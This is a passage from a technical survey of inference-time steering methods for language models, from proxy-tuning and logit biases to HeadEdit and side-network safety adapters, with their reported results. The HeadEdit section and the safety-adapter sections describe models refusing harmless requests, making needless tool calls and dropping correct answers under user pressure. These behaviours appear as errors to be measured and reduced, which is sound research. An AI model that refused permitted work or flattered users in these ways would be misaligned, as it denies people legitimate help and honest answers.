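In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) used the same formula to imitate all the effects of fine-tuning a large model, rather than to change a single attribute such as toxicity. Their expert was the chat version of Llama 2 7B, which Meta had trained with supervised examples and RLHF, and their anti-expert was the untuned 7B model. They added the expert's logits minus the anti-expert's, with α = 1, to the logits of the untuned 13B and 70B models and compared the results with Meta's chat models of those sizes.

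On average over five measures, proxy-tuning closed 91.1% of the gap between the untuned and chat models at 13B and 88.1% at 70B. The results at 70B vary widely (all figures are percentages, and the last column follows from the others):

| Test | 70B untuned | 7B chat alone | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B chat | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm (open-ended instructions, win rate) | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97 |
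| GSM (arithmetic word problems) | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53 |
| ToxiGen (toxic output, lower is better) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65 |
| TruthfulQA, open-ended | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121 |

The average is less impressive than it looks, because the 7B chat model alone closes about 76% of the gap by the same calculation. Combining it with a model ten times its size added only about 12 points. The shortfall is clearest in arithmetic, where the proxy-tuned 70B model beat the 7B chat model by 9 points but was almost 20 points behind the 70B chat model.

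On open-ended TruthfulQA, which asks misleading questions, proxy-tuning gave truthful answers 92.3% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the directly tuned 70B chat model, and its answers were only slightly less informative. Liu and colleagues suggest that leaving the weights alone may preserve knowledge that fine-tuning damages. Such damage is one form of the alignment tax, the loss of general ability that can come with making a model safer. But truthfulness also rose steadily as they increased α from 0.2 to 2.0, while informativeness peaked at 0.4. They attribute the fall in informativeness to the model declining to answer more often, which also makes false answers less likely.

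Steering worked less well on code, where the expert was CodeLlama 7B Python, a Llama 2 model with extensive further training on code. With ten attempts per problem on CodexEval, a set of Python programming problems, the expert alone solved 68.9%, the steered 13B model 65.7% and the steered 70B model 70.7%. Directly tuned 13B and 70B models solved 78.6% and 89.2%. On DS-1000, another set of programming problems, both steered models did worse than the expert alone. The formula can also be read as adding the difference between the large and small untuned models' logits to the small expert's logits. Read this way, the large model contributes what a general-purpose model gains from being larger, which Liu and colleagues suspect is of little use to an expert already specialised in code.

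The difference affects the wording and method of an answer more than its facts. It changed the 13B model's top-ranked token at 13.5% to 24.6% of positions, depending on the test, most often near the start of a response. In arithmetic solutions, it raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 to the left of an equals sign, where the model sets up a calculation, and 0.056 to the right, where there is one correct result. Steering only the first few tokens worked poorly because the base model went back to repeating itself endlessly.

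Adding logits did slightly improve factual accuracy in a test on GPT-3.5. Liu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on recent news and added the resulting change in its logits to GPT-3.5's when choosing among four answers to questions about current events. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%, although the trained Llama model alone scored only 37.2%. They had retrieved the training articles specifically for those questions, so the gain would probably be smaller with ordinary news data.

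### Models with different vocabularies

The formula adds scores token by token, so all three models must use the same vocabulary. Token 509 is "ld" in OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. If 509 stood for something unrelated in another model, adding the two models' scores for it would be meaningless.

*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement by making every model predict bytes. Computers store all text as bytes, and a byte has only 256 possible values, so bytes can serve as a common vocabulary.

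The conversion must handle text that stops in the middle of a token. After the tokens "Hello" and " wor", OLMo 2 1B gives "ld" a probability of about 0.0005, because its training text always had " world" as a single token. After "Hello" alone, it gives " world" a probability of 0.03. The program, ByteSampler, lists every token sequence that the tokenizer could produce and that begins with the bytes written so far, allowing only the last token to run past the end. It multiplies the token probabilities along each sequence, groups the sequences by their next byte and sums each group. The list stays short because only a limited stretch of later text is needed to determine where a token ends. After conversion, OLMo 2 1B predicted English about as well as before, with a score of 0.87 bits per character compared with 0.85 before conversion.

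With all three models scoring the same 256 bytes, the proxy-tuning formula applies unchanged. Hayase and colleagues steered the untuned Llama 3.1 8B with a pair of OLMo 2 1B models, one tuned to follow instructions and one not:

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 1B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (instruction following) | 0.9 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
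| MMLU (general knowledge) | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

They write that the steered model consistently outperformed both the base model and the expert, but their AlpacaEval figures show a tie with the expert. The large gain on MMLU is partly due to format. The questions had four options and came without examples, and the base model scored close to guessing, so it probably failed to answer in the required way. The arithmetic result is stronger evidence, because the prompt included five worked examples that showed the base model what to do, and the steered model still beat both of its components by more than 20 points. The comparison doesn't include a directly tuned Llama 3.1 8B, so we can't calculate how much of the gap steering closed.

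ByteSampler works with the tokenizers of many open models, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V3, but not with those of Gemma or Kimi K2.

### One reward model instead of a pair

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, drop the anti-expert and train one small language model whose log-probabilities are themselves the token rewards. They call it an autoregressive reward model. If π(yₜ) is the probability it gives token yₜ after the preceding text, the reward for a response y is

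r(y) = Σ log π(yₜ), summed over its tokens.

The training data are pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. Training minimises −log σ(b · [r(preferred) − r(rejected)]), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) and b is a constant. This trains the model to give higher scores to tokens that distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones. During generation, the program adds log π(yₜ)/β to the base model's logits. As before, β controls how far the output may drift.

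DPO uses a similar loss but measures each log-probability relative to the model's starting point, so recovering a token reward from a DPO-tuned model requires subtracting the untuned model's log-probability. GenARM leaves the starting point out of its loss, which makes this subtraction unnecessary. Xu and colleagues start from an ordinary small language model and train it only on comparisons between responses. Its scores probably still reflect some of its original preferences, which subtracting the untuned model would have cancelled.

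Subtracting a suitable constant for each prompt turns any reward on complete responses into a log-probability. But generation generally only approximates the best distribution over whole responses, because the program rescales the probabilities after every token.

On 300 prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, GenARM had a 51.4% win rate against DPO, as judged by GPT-4 and counting ties as half a win. With so few prompts, that difference is too small to show which method is better. ARGS, an earlier method that scores unfinished text with a reward model designed for complete responses, had a 26.9% win rate against DPO. The reward model in this test was as large as the base model, at 7 billion parameters.

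Xu and colleagues then used a 7B reward model to steer Tulu 2 models at 7B, 13B and 70B. On AlpacaEval 2, the steered model beat the DPO-trained model at 7B and nearly matched it at 13B. At 70B, steering closed more than 70% of the gap between the unsteered model and the DPO-trained one. Steering also did better at every size than choosing the best of 16 complete responses.

As with expected-reward scorers, a developer can train one reward model per objective and weight them during generation, but each added objective requires another forward pass. *PARM* (2025) replaces these models with a single preference-aware reward model. *UniARM* (2026) describes PARM as combining parts of that model's parameters in proportion to the user's weights.

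### What the small models cost

An and colleagues, whose SWAI method gets its scores from word counts, object that DExperts needs separately fine-tuned models and extra forward passes at every step. On GPT-2 Large, those passes raised the time to generate a 20-token continuation from 0.094 seconds to 0.186 with the smallest pair of models and 0.334 with the largest. Proxy-tuning with a 7B pair made generation about 2.4 times slower for Llama 2 13B and 1.5 times slower for the 70B model, to which the pair adds proportionally less. In a pilot test, running the three models in parallel on three GPUs removed most of the delay, but the GPUs still have to hold the pair's 14 billion parameters.

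Byte-level generation is even slower because the model runs about once per byte instead of once per token. Even without the small pair, Llama 3.1 8B took 13.7 seconds to write 512 bytes byte by byte, compared with 2.85 seconds token by token. GenARM needs only one extra pass per token and took 7.3 seconds to write 128 tokens. Transfer-Q took 130.5 seconds for the same task because it scores each candidate token by writing out a continuation.

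The other drawback is that the small model's errors can pass into the large one's output. Subtraction cancels mistakes that the small model made before tuning, but not those that tuning introduced. If politeness training had also raised the small model's logit for "Sydney" by 2, the steered model would give "Canberra" and "Sydney" equal probabilities of 0.47, even though the large model alone gave "Canberra" a higher probability. Raising α would make this worse. Errors can also pass from the large model to the small one when developers include the large model's logits while training the small one. *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (2025) does this with a weight of 0.8 and warns that too high a weight can make the small model learn the large one's noise.

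None of these small models uses the base model's hidden states, so one Llama 2 pair could steer both the 13B and the 70B model, and fine-tuning the base model doesn't change what the pair adds to the logits for a given text. But the pair also can't adjust to what the base model has learned. An expert that has learned to decline questions it can't answer may cause the base model to decline them too, even if the base model could answer them.

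## Corrections at the output layer

Unlike a separate small model, an add-on at the output layer can use the base model's final hidden state, h. The unembedding matrix, W_U, turns h into logits: z = W_U h. The add-on can correct these logits by adding either the same scores at every step or scores that vary with h. Both methods take little compute because they don't run a second language model.

### One bias for every step

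The simplest correction is a list δ of numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary, added to the logits at every generation step. Several commercial interfaces accept such a list for models whose weights are private. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, learned all 128,256 numbers for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from sampled responses, their rewards and the model's token probabilities.

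The ideal correction for a token is log E[exp(r/β)], its log-mean-exp value divided by β. This depends on the preceding text, so a fixed list of corrections can match it exactly only if the differences between tokens' values are the same after every prefix. Cohen and colleagues approximate it with an average. They define Z(v) as the mean of exp(r/β) over responses with token v inserted at a random position, and set δ(v) = log Z(v), up to a constant that doesn't affect the probabilities.

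Inserting every token into many responses would take far too long, so the method reweights ordinary responses instead. Whenever a token v appears at a sampled position, the program adds exp(r/β)/p to v's total, where r is the response's reward and p is the probability the base model gave v there. It then divides the total by the number of sampled positions. When the goal is a correct answer, r is 0 for a correct response and minus infinity for a wrong one, so exp(r/β) is 1 or 0.

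Suppose the program samples 100 positions, and at each the base model gives "Therefore" a probability of 0.1 and "Perhaps" a probability of 0.5. "Therefore" appears 10 times, and 6 of those responses end with the right answer, so its total is 6/0.1 = 60. Dividing by the 100 positions gives a Z of 0.6. "Perhaps" appears 50 times, 20 of them in correct responses, so its total is 20/0.5 = 40 and its Z is 0.4. Dividing by p corrects for how often each token appears, so Z is the share of that token's responses that are correct. The bias then favours "Therefore" by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41.

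This requires no gradients, but the estimates for rare tokens are noisy because a single appearance at a probability of 0.001 counts as 1,000. Cohen and colleagues therefore add a small constant to every Z before taking the logarithm, which pulls the estimates for tokens with little evidence towards a common value.

The bias raised accuracy on the 5,000 test problems of MATH, a mathematics benchmark, from 30.3% to 33.1%, each with a 95% interval of about ±1.3 points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it raised accuracy from 22.2% to 28.9%, but this larger gain was only three more correct answers on a 45-question test (13 instead of 10). A LoRA trained by reinforcement learning got 14 correct.

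Cohen and colleagues also trained biases to shorten answers. The average response to a MATH problem fell from 941 to 864 tokens for Llama and from 316 to 299 for Gemma 2 9B. For Qwen3-4B it stayed at 1,018, close to the limit of 1,024, so most of its answers were probably cut off. The LoRA shortened Llama's responses to 466 tokens.

Judging by the tokens it promotes and suppresses, much of the accuracy bias's improvement on MATH probably comes from ending responses cleanly, not from better mathematics. Of the 5,739 different tokens in the steered responses, it makes 137 more likely and 5,602 less likely. The tokens it promotes most include the end-of-text marker and "Problem", which the test program treats as a signal to stop. Those it suppresses most include "Question", "Examples" and "Lesson", which tend to open a new exercise or a tutorial page. The shortening bias promotes a single line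 break, suppresses a double one, and strongly suppresses "Check", so it may also remove useful verification.

A theorem in the same work gives a minimum gain in reward for a fixed bias:

V₀/R · (1 − exp(−R/β)) − R ε √(T/8).

V₀ is the variance of the reward under the base model, R is the reward's range, T is the response length, and ε measures how far the ideal correction differs from the fixed list. For a reward of 0 or 1, the first term is at most 0.25. At 1,024 tokens, the second term cancels that maximum once ε reaches 0.022, which is tiny for a distance summed over the whole vocabulary. The theorem also assumes a bounded reward, but the accuracy experiments used minus infinity for wrong answers. The theorem explains when a fixed bias could work but gives little assurance about a real model.

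A fixed list can't express conditional rules. It can make digits more likely, but they will be the same digits in every problem, and it can't make unnecessary tool calls less likely without doing the same to necessary ones.

SWAI relaxes this slightly, because it promotes only tokens that the model already ranks highly, and those change with the context. The method suits properties that depend mainly on vocabulary. In tests by An and colleagues, GPT-4o judged that 84.5% of the texts steered for reading level matched the requested level, compared with 37.1% for prompting, although prompting is a weak baseline for a model without instruction tuning.

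### A linear change to the output embeddings

Each row of W_U belongs to one token and is called its output embedding, e_v. The token's logit is the dot product h·e_v. Han, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, proposed LM-Steer, which replaces every output embedding with

e′_v = (I + εW) e_v,

where W is a learned square matrix, I is the identity matrix and ε is an adjustable strength. The new logit is h·e_v + ε h·(W e_v). Because the second term contains h, the same token can gain in one context and lose in another. For GPT-2 Large, W has 1,280 rows and columns, or about 1.6 million numbers, which is 0.2% of the model's size.

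Unlike the fixed bias above, W must be trained with gradients. Training sets ε to a small positive value and maximises the probability of texts in the desired style. If texts in the opposite style are available, training also maximises their probability, using −ε. During generation the user can choose any ε, and a negative value reverses the style. Adding two matrices combines their styles, but the styles are not independent, because a more negative tone also tends to bring more toxic language.

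On the toxicity test that DExperts used, LM-Steer cut the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 52% to 8.9% on GPT-2 Large, compared with 12.8% for DExperts. LM-Steer also had a lower perplexity (28.3) than DExperts. Generation took 1.24 times as long as without steering.

Han and colleagues included a learned fixed bias as a baseline, and it cut the toxic share to 15.4%, achieving about 85% of LM-Steer's reduction. This suggests that avoiding toxicity in this test mostly means avoiding certain words. Context mattered more for sentiment. On prompts that GPT-2 always continued negatively, the fixed bias made 25.6% of continuations positive, while LM-Steer made 41.2% positive with much lower perplexity.

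Human raters again saw a smaller effect than the automatic classifier. Four students compared 50 of LM-Steer's outputs with plain GPT-2's. They found LM-Steer less toxic in 24.5% of judgements, GPT-2 less toxic in 19.0%, and no difference in the rest. If each student judged every pair, that is 49 judgements against 38, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

An LM-Steer can also be transferred to another model through a linear map between the two models' embeddings. For plain GPT-2, the most toxic continuation had an average toxicity of 0.527. A steer transferred from GPT-2 Large to the smallest GPT-2 reduced this to 0.307, close to the 0.296 achieved by a steer trained directly on the smaller model. On GPT-2 Medium, the transferred steer reached 0.308 and the directly trained one 0.215. Han and colleagues note that the method is better suited to properties of wording than to tasks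 such as persuasion by logical argument.

### HeadEdit

A chat model may refuse a harmless request, call a tool for a question it could answer itself, or abandon a correct answer because the user objects (a form of sycophancy). In *HeadEdit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) suspected that the final hidden state often contains the information needed to avoid such errors, but that W_U fails to turn it into the right logits.

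The method starts with pairs of completions for the same prompt, one good and one bad. For tool use, the bad completion is an unnecessary tool call that the model made, and the good one is the correct answer that the same model gave without tools. The program appends each completion to the prompt, runs the frozen model over both and records the final hidden states. It summarises each completion as one vector, either an early state or an average over several tokens, and subtracts the good vector from the bad one.

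These differences, from hundreds of pairs, form a table with one row per pair. The program subtracts the average difference from every row and applies singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions and orders them from most to least by how much the rows vary along them. The first r directions become the columns of a matrix V, and HeadEdit changes only the part of the hidden state in the subspace they span. He and colleagues tried values of r from 1 to 8.

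Subtracting the average removes features that all the pairs share, such as the difference in format between a tool call and a sentence, but it can also remove part of the behaviour itself. For tool use on Llama 3.2 3B, the eight directions captured only 43% of the average difference (measured by squared length), so He and colleagues made the average one of the eight. In a comparison at fixed strength, this change raised the accuracy of the model's tool decisions from 65.6% to 66.8%, and the share of necessary calls it still made from 94.0% to 97.5%.

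During generation, HeadEdit changes the logits by

Δz = −α (W_U V)(Vᵀh).

The r numbers in Vᵀh measure how far the current hidden state h extends along each direction. Each column of W_U V is a fixed pattern of scores over the vocabulary. HeadEdit weights the r patterns by those r numbers, adds them up and subtracts α times the sum from the logits. This is equivalent to shrinking the component of h in the subspace before multiplying by W_U. Setting α = 1 removes that component, and setting α above 1 reverses it.

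HeadEdit has the same algebraic form as an LM-Steer with εW = −αVVᵀ, so it is more restricted than LM-Steer in general. It doesn't require gradient training, because the decomposition supplies V directly and a search on a separate set of prompts selects r and α. On Qwen3-4B, 50 pairs were enough to reduce unnecessary refusals, and results became steadier at around 400 to 550 pairs. The same V remains partly useful after preference tuning.

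### A rank-one example

Suppose the hidden state has two entries, V is the single direction v = (1, 0), and α = 1. The two candidate first tokens are "call tool", whose embedding is (1, 1), and "answer directly", whose embedding is (0, 0). The logit of "call tool" is the sum of the hidden state's two entries, and the logit of "answer directly" is 0, so the log-odds of a tool call equal the tool token's logit. W_U v is (1, 0), so the correction changes only the tool token's logit.

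Suppose h = (3, −1) for the question "What is 7 × 8?". The log-odds of calling a calculator are 2, so the model calls one with probability 0.88. Since vᵀh = 3, the correction is −3, which lowers the log-odds to −1 and the probability to 0.27.

For "What is the weather in Oslo now?", suppose h = (0.5, 2). The log-odds are 2.5, so the probability of a tool call is 0.92. Since vᵀh is 0.5, the correction is −0.5, which lowers the probability only to 0.88. If the first entry of h were −1, the correction would be +1, making a tool call more likely.

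A fixed bias of −3 would have corrected the output on the first prompt equally well, but on the second it would have cut the probability of a necessary call to 0.38.

The example works because the invented hidden states have a large first entry when the call is unnecessary, but HeadEdit doesn't guarantee that real states will. V comes from states recorded after the good and bad completions have diverged, whereas the edit acts earlier, on the state at the end of the prompt. He and colleagues therefore tested whether V picks out useful information that early. They trained linear classifiers on Qwen3-4B's state at the end of the prompt to predict whether a tool was necessary. The area under the ROC curve was 0.939 with the full state, 0.810 with just the eight numbers in Vᵀh, and 0.711 with eight random directions.

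HeadEdit also worked better where these predictions were right. It corrected 56.8% of the model's errors when both classifiers were right, 36.9% when only the full-state classifier was right, and 16.0% when both were wrong. However, a direction that predicts behaviour doesn't necessarily control it. He and colleagues also made equally large logit changes along random directions, which didn't consistently improve the model's behaviour.

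### Results on nine settings

He and colleagues tested three behaviours on three models. For tool use, accuracy is the share of prompts on which the model correctly decides whether to call a tool. For refusals, it is the share on which the model answers a harmless request or refuses an unsafe one. For sycophancy, it is the share of factually correct answers under pressure from the user. The last column gives the best of four activation-steering methods fitted to the same pairs.

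| Behaviour | Model | Unedited accuracy (%) | HeadEdit (%) | Best activation steering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Qwen3-4B | 57.0 | 66.1 | 58.2 |
| Tool use | Gemma 3 4B | 52.0 | 54.9 | 53.0 |
| Tool use | Llama 3.2 3B | 63.2 | 67.0 | 70.0 |
| Refusals | Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 71.6 | 70.8 |
| Refusals | Gemma 3 4B | 65.7 | 70.3 | 70.6 |
| Refusals | Llama 3.2 3B | 85.1 | 86.9 | 85.9 |
| Sycophancy | Qwen3-4B | 37.8 | 47.1 | 45.7 |
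| Sycophancy | Gemma 3 4B | 25.3 | 30.9 | 26.5 |
| Sycophancy | Llama 3.2 3B | 42.7 | 49.4 | 44.5 |

HeadEdit improved on the unedited model in every setting and beat all of the four methods it was compared with in seven settings. The clearest exception was tool use on Llama, where contrastive activation addition (CAA), which adds an average-difference steering vector, reached 70.0%. Both methods prevented about the same share of unnecessary calls, but CAA kept 91.8% of the necessary ones, compared with 86.6% for HeadEdit.

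Qwen3-4B's behaviour changed the most. It called a tool on 52.9% of the prompts that didn't need one, down from 97.8%, but also on only 80.9% of the prompts that did, down from 99.7%. Across the 2,250 test prompts, that is roughly 440 fewer unnecessary calls and 240 more missed ones. Accuracy weights both errors equally, but a user might not. In the benchmark, a tool is necessary if the model gets the answer wrong without one, so a missed call usually means a wrong answer, while an unnecessary call may only waste time. If a missed call is more than about twice as bad as an unnecessary one, the edit makes this model worse.

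The refusal results don't show this trade-off. With HeadEdit, Qwen3-4B answered 72.2% of harmless requests, up from 57.3%, and all three models refused exactly as many unsafe requests as before.

All these gains depend on changing the first token of the response. HeadEdit edited only that position, and the model always chose the token with the highest logit, so the edit had no effect unless it changed which token ranked highest. The unedited model generated the rest. This approach suits tool calls and refusals, which are usually recognisable from the start, but it provides little evidence about behaviours that develop mid-answer.

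Editing one token also adds almost no computation. Qwen3-4B generated 28.32 tokens per second with or without HeadEdit. Effects on other abilities were mostly small. The edit against sycophancy lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, by 5.2 points but raised its accuracy on GPQA by 3.8. Llama's average GPQA accuracy fell by 0.6 to 3.2 points, depending on the edit.

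He et al. also applied CAA at the last layer of Qwen3-4B, for the first token only. This adds the same vector for every prompt, much like a fixed bias. It changed the logits every time but never the response. They reported only one strength per behaviour, so a higher strength might have worked.

### What the final hidden state leaves out

A correction at the output layer can use only the information already in h. If two prompts produce the same h, they receive the same correction, even if only one requires a tool. If h doesn't encode whether the base model can answer without a tool, rescaling part of h won't add that information. LM-Steer and HeadEdit also use h only linearly, so information that h encodes nonlinearly may not help them.

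The unembedding matrix imposes another limit. A hidden state has far fewer entries than the vocabulary has tokens, so every change to the logits that passes through W_U is a combination of that smaller number of patterns. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) showed that if the hidden state has too few entries for the variety of next-token distributions in a language, the model must get some of them wrong. Similarly, *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* points out that steering through h generally can't reproduce the distribution with the best balance of reward and KL divergence, even with a different vector at every position. A fixed list δ avoids this restriction because it doesn't pass through W_U, but it is the same in every context.

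The limit probably matters less when behaviour depends on one token. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) proves that a hidden state with as few as two entries can be enough to identify the most likely next token and give it almost exactly the right probability. For a decision such as whether to begin a refusal, missing information is therefore likely to be the bigger obstacle. Later layers may have discarded something useful that earlier layers computed, and the states of earlier tokens affect h only through what the attention heads have copied from them.

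## Side networks that read the model's hidden states

A side network can use hidden states from earlier layers and combine them nonlinearly, unlike the corrections at the output layer.

### Side-tuning

The idea grew out of a simpler design that doesn't read hidden states at all. Zhang, Sax and colleagues (2019), in *Side-Tuning*, ran a second network S beside a frozen base network B, gave both the same input x, and blended their outputs:

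R(x) = α B(x) + (1 − α) S(x).

Training adjusts the side network S and the blending weight α but never the base network B. The output comes entirely from B when α = 1 and entirely from S when α = 0. The latter amounts to ordinary fine-tuning if S began as a copy of B. Because B never changes, learning a new task can't erase an old one, and a developer can keep one side network per task.

Most of the experiments involved images. When networks had to learn twelve vision tasks one after another, side-tuning had an average rank of 1.33 among six methods, and the runner-up had 2.42. The only language test used BERT, an early transformer, to answer questions about a passage. Side-tuning gave exactly the right answer 79.6% of the time, compared with 79.0% for fine-tuning and 49.4% for a small readout trained on the frozen BERT's output. The side network was a second BERT, so this result is little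 evidence of how well a small attachment would do.

### Ladder side-tuning

Sung, Cho and Bansal (2022), in *LST*, added connections from the base model's layers to the side network, like the rungs of a ladder, mainly to save memory during training. LoRA changes weights inside the model, so training it means tracing how each change affects every later layer and storing the intermediate results needed to do so. A ladder side network sends nothing back into the base model, so training runs the base model forward and backpropagates only through the side network.

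The side network is a narrow transformer. With the usual reduction factor of 8, its hidden states have 96 entries where those of the base model, T5-base, have 768. The input to side layer i is

μᵢ Wᵢ hᵢ + (1 − μᵢ) sᵢ₋₁.

Here hᵢ is the base model's hidden state at that layer, Wᵢ is a learned matrix that shrinks it to 96 entries, and sᵢ₋₁ is the output of the previous side layer. The gate μᵢ is a learned number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5, so each layer initially weights the two sources equally. After the last side layer, another learned matrix enlarges the result to 768 entries, and the base model's unembedding matrix turns it into logits, which are used instead of the base model's own.

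On GLUE, a collection of short language-understanding tasks, ladder side-tuning needed much less training memory than full fine-tuning or LoRA but was slightly less accurate. With T5-base, full fine-tuning took 17.6 GB and scored 85.2 on average, LoRA took 12.6 GB and scored 85.3, and ladder side-tuning took 5.5 GB and scored 84.1. A developer can use the saved memory for a larger base model. With T5-large, ladder side-tuning took 12.2 GB and scored 87.1. However, the larger model then has to run at every use, and running it took more than three times as much memory as running T5-base.

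Sung and colleagues also tested a version with a single connection just before the output, as in side-tuning. It did much worse, so access to the intermediate layers matters, at least for transformers. *Low-rank Attention Side-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) criticises the ladder design for being less accurate than the best methods that train parts inside the model. GLUE tasks require only labels and similarity scores, so these results don't show whether such a narrow network can write good text.

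### Classifying with the base model's hidden states

Apple researchers Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025) adapted the ladder design to safety in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*. They use small side networks, called Disentangled Safety Adapters (DSAs), both to detect unsafe text and to change what the model writes.

The detector replaces a guardrail, a separate model that checks requests or responses. A guardrail as large as the base model doubles the compute. A DSA detector is one-sixteenth as wide as the base model and reads hidden states that the base model has already computed, so it adds less than 1% to the compute.

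On Qwen2.5 7B, the ladder detector recognised unsafe requests with an area under the ROC curve of 0.93, compared with 0.90 for both a fine-tuned 7B guardrail and a small standalone one. When the task was to spot summaries that contradict their source document, the ladder detector and the 7B guardrail both reached 0.88, while the small standalone model reached 0.61.

A linear classifier on the hidden states of the best single layer also did well on Qwen, scoring 0.83 on summaries. On Mistral 7B it reached only 0.62, compared with 0.90 for the ladder detector. A simpler side network, which read every Mistral layer but had no attention heads of its own, reached 0.72. Checking a summary means comparing it with distant parts of the document, so the ladder network probably benefits from moving information between tokens itself, which none of the output-layer corrections can do.

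### Mixing two sets of logits

To change the text, a DSA produces logits of its own, and the program mixes them with the base model's:

p = softmax[λ z_base + (1 − λ) z_adapter].

At λ = 1 the output comes only from the base model, and at λ = 0 only from the adapter. Values in between average the log-odds of the two, with weight λ on the base model. Suppose the reply to a harmful request can start with one of two tokens, one that begins to comply and one that begins to refuse. If the base model's log-odds of complying are 2 and the adapter's are −3, the probability of complying is 0.88 at λ = 1, 0.38 at λ = 0.5 and 0.05 at λ = 0. A developer can change λ at any time without retraining.

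Krishna and colleagues train the adapter with DPO on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. The loss compares the probabilities that the mixture gives each answer with those from a copy whose adapter keeps its initial weights. Training updates only the adapter's weights, so the adapter learns to work with one particular base model.

That base model was Zephyr 7B, which can follow instructions but has had no explicit safety training. The lack of safety training makes the adapter's effect easy to see, but the results don't show how much a DSA would add to a model that already refuses most harmful requests.

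### Three ways to build the adapter

The plain ladder version (LST) is trained with λ = 0, so it has to generate the entire answer. Krishna and colleagues first trained the side network to match Zephyr's predictions on up to 5 billion tokens of general text and then on 500,000 instruction examples, but it still generated poor answers.

An improved version, LST+, trains with λ = 0.5, so the base model contributes to every token. It also replaces the gates with cross-attention, in which the side network's tokens attend to the base model's hidden states. Sung and colleagues had tried cross-attention on GLUE and found it unstable and slightly less accurate than gates (83.0 against 83.8). Krishna and colleagues' version first compresses the hidden states through a rank-8 projection, and it gave the best results.

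Krishna and colleagues describe the LST+ output as a residual, meaning a correction to the base model's logits. But the mixing rule averages the two sets of logits instead of adding them. An adapter that gave every token a logit of 0 would halve the base model's logits, which has the same effect as doubling the temperature. If z\* stands for the ideal logits, the adapter has to learn

z_adapter = 2z\* − z_base.

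In the example above, moving the base model's log-odds from 2 to −3 at λ = 0.5 requires an adapter with log-odds of −8. With the same adapter, lowering λ to 0.4 moves the mixture past the target, to −4. With a perfect adapter, the only effect would be stronger steering, but a small adapter's logits are a poor substitute for the base model's on ordinary tokens, so the text gets worse as the base model's share shrinks.

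The most resource-intensive version copies the last two layers of the base model and trains a LoRA on the copies, instead of using a narrow side network. The original layers produce the logits z_base and the copies produce the logits z_adapter, both from the same earlier hidden states. Before training, z_base and z_adapter are identical, so the adapter initially generates text as well as the base model.

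For an input of 500 tokens, LST+ increases the number of arithmetic operations by 0.72%, and the duplicated layers increase it by 6.28%. The ladder designs have a smaller advantage in delay. In a timing test, a plain ladder network slowed Qwen2.5 7B by about 5%, while the duplicated layers slowed Zephyr by about 7%. Krishna and colleagues hadn't optimised their code for speed.

### Switching the adapter on only for unsafe requests

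The last component uses a DSA detector to choose λ for each request. If the detector classifies the request as safe, the component sets λ to 1 and the base model answers alone. Otherwise it sets λ to a lower value, which was 0 in the main results. Krishna and colleagues call this targeted alignment.

Krishna and colleagues measured general ability with the knowledge test MMLU and with MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to varied questions. StrongREJECT rates how useful an answer to a harmful request is, so a lower score is safer. The JailbreakBench score is the percentage of safe responses to 100 harmful requests. Figures marked "about" are calculated from percentages they report.

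| Version of Zephyr 7B | MT-Bench | MMLU | StrongREJECT (lower is safer) | JailbreakBench (% safe) | Added compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.07 | 51.20 | 0.58 | 15 | none |
| LoRA trained with DPO | 6.37 | 45.99 | 0.04 | 66 | none |
| LST+ without the switch (λ = 0.4) | about 6.4 | – | about 0.32 | – | 0.7% |
| Duplicated layers without the switch (λ = 0) | about 6.5 | – | about 0.08 | – | 6.3% |
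| LST+ with the switch (λ = 0) | 6.89 | 48.69 | 0.04 | 74 | under 2% |
| Duplicated layers with the switch (λ = 0) | 7.07 | 50.15 | 0.11 | 55 | under 8% |

Without the switch, LST+ at its best setting cut the StrongREJECT score by only 45%, compared with LoRA's 93%, and lost about as much on MT-Bench as LoRA did. Reducing λ further quickly damaged its answers. The switch confines that damage to requests the detector flags, so Krishna and colleagues could set λ to 0 and still keep most of the MT-Bench score.

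This makes the StrongREJECT score of 0.04 harder to interpret, because an incoherent answer to a harmful request is useless and therefore counts as safe. Krishna and colleagues make this point about the plain ladder version, whose poor writing contributed to its low score. The same probably applies to LST+ at λ = 0, since the adapter then writes the whole answer. LST+ leads LoRA on JailbreakBench by only eight requests out of 100, which could be chance.

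The switch's drawbacks are clearer with the duplicated layers, because their output is good even without it. Adding the switch restored the full MT-Bench score but raised StrongREJECT from about 0.08 to 0.11, presumably because the detector missed some harmful requests. The detector also flagged some harmless ones. All the tests used the highest-ranked token at every step, so any request that the detector passed as safe got exactly the base model's answer. With LST+, the MMLU score fell by 2.51 points, so the detector must have flagged at least 2.5% of the questions, or about 350 of 14,000.

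Much of the advantage over LoRA comes from the switch rather than the adapter. A developer could use the detector to send unsafe requests to the LoRA version or to a fixed refusal, but Krishna and colleagues tested neither option. The LoRA version would have to process the flagged request again with different weights, whereas a DSA reuses the hidden states. A fixed refusal would take no extra computation, but the system would refuse every harmless request the detector flagged by mistake.

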